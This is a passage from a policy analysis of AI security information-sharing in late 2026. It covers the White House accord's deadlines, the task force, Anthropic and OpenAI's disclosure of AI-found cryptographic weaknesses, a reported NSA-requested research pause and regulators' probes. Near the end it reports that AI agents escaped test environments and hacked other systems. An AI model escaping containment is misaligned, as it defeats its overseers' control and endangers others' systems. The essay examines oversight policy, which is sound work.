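| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | An auditor with several clients can carry lessons between them |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Other developers can compare it with their own plans |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Customers can write them into contracts, if the company publishes them |
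| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is keeping its promises | Little, unless the committee publishes what it finds |

None of these commitments requires a company to report an attack to an agency or warn a competitor about one. They will affect sharing indirectly, probably mostly through the auditors. If an auditor finds that a developer's test models can reach the open internet through a forgotten connection, it could look for the same fault at its next client without saying where it first saw it. That works only if the companies hire some of the same auditors and the audit contracts allow it.

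Companies could also technically keep their promises without doing much. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Each of the six companies also appears to set its own minimum standards, which would make the standards hard to compare, and a company that set a low one could truthfully say it had met it.

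### The task force and the missing agency

Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, whom Trump put in charge of the Pentagon's research in 2025, and Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, whom he put in charge of the federal personnel office and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the same year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, attended the meeting that set the deadlines.

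Somebody needs to coordinate, because a developer may have to tell CISA about an intruder, Gold Eagle about flaws in other people's software and the NSA about a model's hacking ability. Officials also disagree with each other. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the task force's mandate as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

Critics say that the task force lacks technical expertise and has no place for CISA, the agency with the most experience working with critical infrastructure. By mid-2025 nearly 1,000 people, about a third of CISA's workforce, had already left or been removed from active service. In March 2026 Nick Andersen, the acting director, announced plans to hire more than 300. But the president's budget for fiscal 2027 proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions, though some of them may already be vacant.

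The administration does not appear to have explained publicly why it left CISA out. It has responded to the wider complaint by saying it will rebuild the agency. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, said in June that this would take about 12 months, possibly longer, once the Senate had confirmed a new director.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, offers a better defence of the task force. He argues that the NSA, which Clayton oversees, is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the leading models and handle an unexpected crisis in encryption. That largely answers the complaint about expertise, as long as the task force listens to the NSA's specialists. But the NSA's expertise does not replace CISA's relationships. A rural hospital whose AI assistant has leaked patients' records has probably never spoken to the NSA, and might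 hesitate to call a spy agency.

### What the companies found and whom they told

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank logins and private messages, and it works because computers would take impractically long to solve certain mathematical problems. If someone finds a shortcut through one of those problems, every product that relies on it becomes weaker at once. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, would provide such a shortcut for many methods now in use, so NIST has published post-quantum standards based on different mathematics. Organisations have been moving to them slowly.

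Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began privately warning the NSA and CAISI in the summer of 2026, according to VandeHei, that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI say that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also say that the weaknesses have always existed, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

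Neither the 2015 Act nor the accord's published deadlines required the companies to report any of this. They may have given up some legal protection, since the Act generally does not protect a report sent to the NSA or CAISI before it is sent to CISA. A lawsuit over such a report is hard to imagine, though, because nobody owns the mathematics.

On 30 November, Anthropic published another discovery, a theoretical attack against some of the new post-quantum methods. It had first shown the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond anything that exists, so publishing it endangered nobody. Independent experts could say within days that it was not a practical threat, whereas only a small group could make the same check on the unpublished findings.

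### A confusing week

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes its research on post-quantum methods |
| 2 December | Federal agencies announce that AI companies have disclosed other discoveries, and the NSA calls for faster upgrades |
| 3 December | NIST says that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue their joint statement |
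| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering restrictions on research |
| 8 December | The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause |

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office said the companies' discoveries affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed a faster move in their own statement (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

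The two official messages can both be right, although they sound contradictory. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data that they hope to read later. A diplomatic cable sent today may still be sensitive in ten years, so it needs the new protection now even if no adversary can decrypt it yet.

Few people outside the government could work this out in the first few days, because the agencies named no affected methods and did not explain how serious the weaknesses were. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the disclosure "messy and confusing" and describes the speculation that followed, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in security companies soared, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not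 ending*. A US official had to tell people that they did not need to hoard food. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian says he thinks the government's silence did avoidable harm. He complains that NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, published one short statement late in the day and did not link to it from its home page. As he understands it, the cryptographers who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to the findings if they spoke. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST as its public voice. He mainly fears that important systems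 will fail in a panicked upgrade, made without the years of planning and testing that went into fixing the millennium bug.

The critics have a good case about severity, which the government could have discussed without revealing the mathematics. An organisation with 10,000 devices to upgrade needs to know whether it has months or years. The companies know what they found, so their own plans are a rough guide, though they may have other reasons to hurry, including their reputations. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. By comparison, an executive order that Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems.

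Coordinated disclosure is harder for these findings than for the PHP flaws, where the maintainers could publish a repair as soon as they finished it. Here the replacement already exists, but every organisation has to install it in its own systems, which takes years. Keeping the details secret for that long may be impossible. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others probably can too. If four other laboratories each had a 20% chance a year of finding the same weaknesses (an invented figure), there would be a 59% chance that at least one would find them in the first year and a 97% chance over four years.

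### The reported pause

VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times reported that the NSA had made the request to OpenAI and Anthropic, and wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had held back since October and that Google had almost completely stopped in November, dates repeated in Faisal (2026), *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*. The news site The Information reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November.

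The NSA has disputed these reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The joint statement does not mention a pause. It describes testing models' cryptographic abilities as something the companies do, and it argues against slowing legitimate research, which suggests that someone had proposed slowing it. There probably was a request, since several news organisations with their own sources describe one, but it may have been informal enough for the NSA to describe it differently.

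The NSA may also want lasting rules. It is weighing proposals that would require security clearances for people doing sensitive work and let it see significant findings first, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The proposals would also limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptography (The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*).

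Requiring clearances would reduce the risk of a spy inside a laboratory, but the government normally grants them only to US citizens, so the requirement would also exclude many of the people best able to do the work. Limits on commercial users would stop some criminals, but they would also stop engineers who want to check a company's own encryption before relying on it. The companies are already moving towards such limits. In their joint statement, they promise stronger safeguards against models that help to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

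Giving the NSA a first look raises the most difficult question, because the agency could use a weakness for spying for as long as no one else knew of it. The government's procedure for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret exempts reports made through CISA's programme. The AI companies reported to the NSA and CAISI instead, and nobody has said publicly whether the exemption covers them. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

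### Goldwasser's argument for continuing the research

Shafi Goldwasser of MIT, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She considers it essential to disclose dangerous discoveries responsibly, especially when defenders need time to assess them and respond, but she opposes slowing down discovery itself.

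Goldwasser's main reason for opposing research controls is that people trust an encryption method because experts have spent decades trying to break it. If they stop trying, its weaknesses remain, and defenders learn of them later. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not stop potential adversaries from making the same ones. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which her article discloses, but her position has wide support. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that independent experts, as well as large companies, say research controls would harm national security.

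The best reply is that a pause could help prevent theft. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. A rival that would need two years to make a discovery could get it in an afternoon by copying the right files, and every new result gives a thief more to take. If American laboratories are well ahead, a short pause could give them time to improve their security. The argument weakens as rivals catch up, and outsiders cannot tell how far behind those rivals are.

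A pause would also make it harder for defenders to decide what to fix first. Once researchers have found a weakness, they need to study it further to learn how bad it is and which systems are most exposed. The companies chose narrower measures, at least in public. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld both their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries, since even the timing could help a rival judge how hard the problem is. These measures address theft directly and let the research continue, so they seem a better first response than a halt, provided that the security is good enough. Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems in October reached no research, but it is a reason to have an outsider check that security.

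### When the partner is also the investigator

The FTC was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI while the companies were sharing their findings with another part of the US government. It began the consumer protection inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had sent both companies subpoenas. According to CBS News, the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

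Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts this testing outside the AI Act.

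The roles overlap even inside the task force. Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, became the FTC's chairman in 2025, so executives who speak frankly to the task force have reason to wonder whether the FTC will hear what they say. The NSA's position may be more awkward. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of it. A developer that tells the NSA about a model's new ability may therefore be giving the government a reason to delay that model.

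All this could make companies share less, because a company that discloses an escape shows investigators what to ask about. The 2015 Act stops American regulators from using shared threat indicators in enforcement actions, but it may not cover an account of a developer's own failed test, and it does not bind the European Commission.

The example of the ten AI developers shows how large the effect could be. With no remedy in place, each developer gains $600,000 a year if all of them share. Suppose that sharing a report brings a 5% chance of an investigation costing $10 million. The expected cost of $500,000 cuts the gain to $100,000, while a developer that stays silent as the others share still gains $900,000.

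That calculation holds only if silence keeps investigators away. If auditors, victims or journalists would expose the incident anyway, staying silent carries the same risk, so the developer has less to lose by speaking. A regulator can make sharing the safer choice by punishing concealment more severely than the incident. This is the main argument for backing voluntary programmes with a regulator, and it depends on whether the regulator can find what companies hide.

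Experience gives some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Companies that contributed to the 2023 security guidelines later tested models in environments that, according to experts, lacked proper controls. The accord had no dates until the task force met the companies, and its commitments still carry no stated penalty. But officials can invoke promises they cannot enforce. According to Caputo and colleagues, Clayton responded to the cryptography statement by reminding the companies to act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord".

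Companies and their lawyers often say that they fear regulators, but there is no good measurement of how much investigations reduce sharing. Nobody appears to have compared the number of reports before and after an investigation began. The cryptography case is some evidence that investigations do not discourage sharing in general, because Anthropic and OpenAI kept consulting the government about their findings after the FTC had confirmed its subpoenas. But they were reporting weaknesses in mathematics that other people had chosen, and finding those weaknesses reflected well on their models. A company has much more reason to stay quiet when its own carelessness let an agent escape. Google and Meta also disclosed escapes that summer and are not named in Bloomberg's report, so disclosure alone does not explain which companies the Commission chose.

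American aviation reduces this conflict by having different agencies collect reports and enforce the rules. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The regulator can still investigate crashes. A similar arrangement for AI would need a host that companies do not fear. CAISI cannot fine anyone, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic's models offline in June. CISA has little power to punish AI developers and already receives reports from companies, so it would be the more natural choice if it had enough staff.
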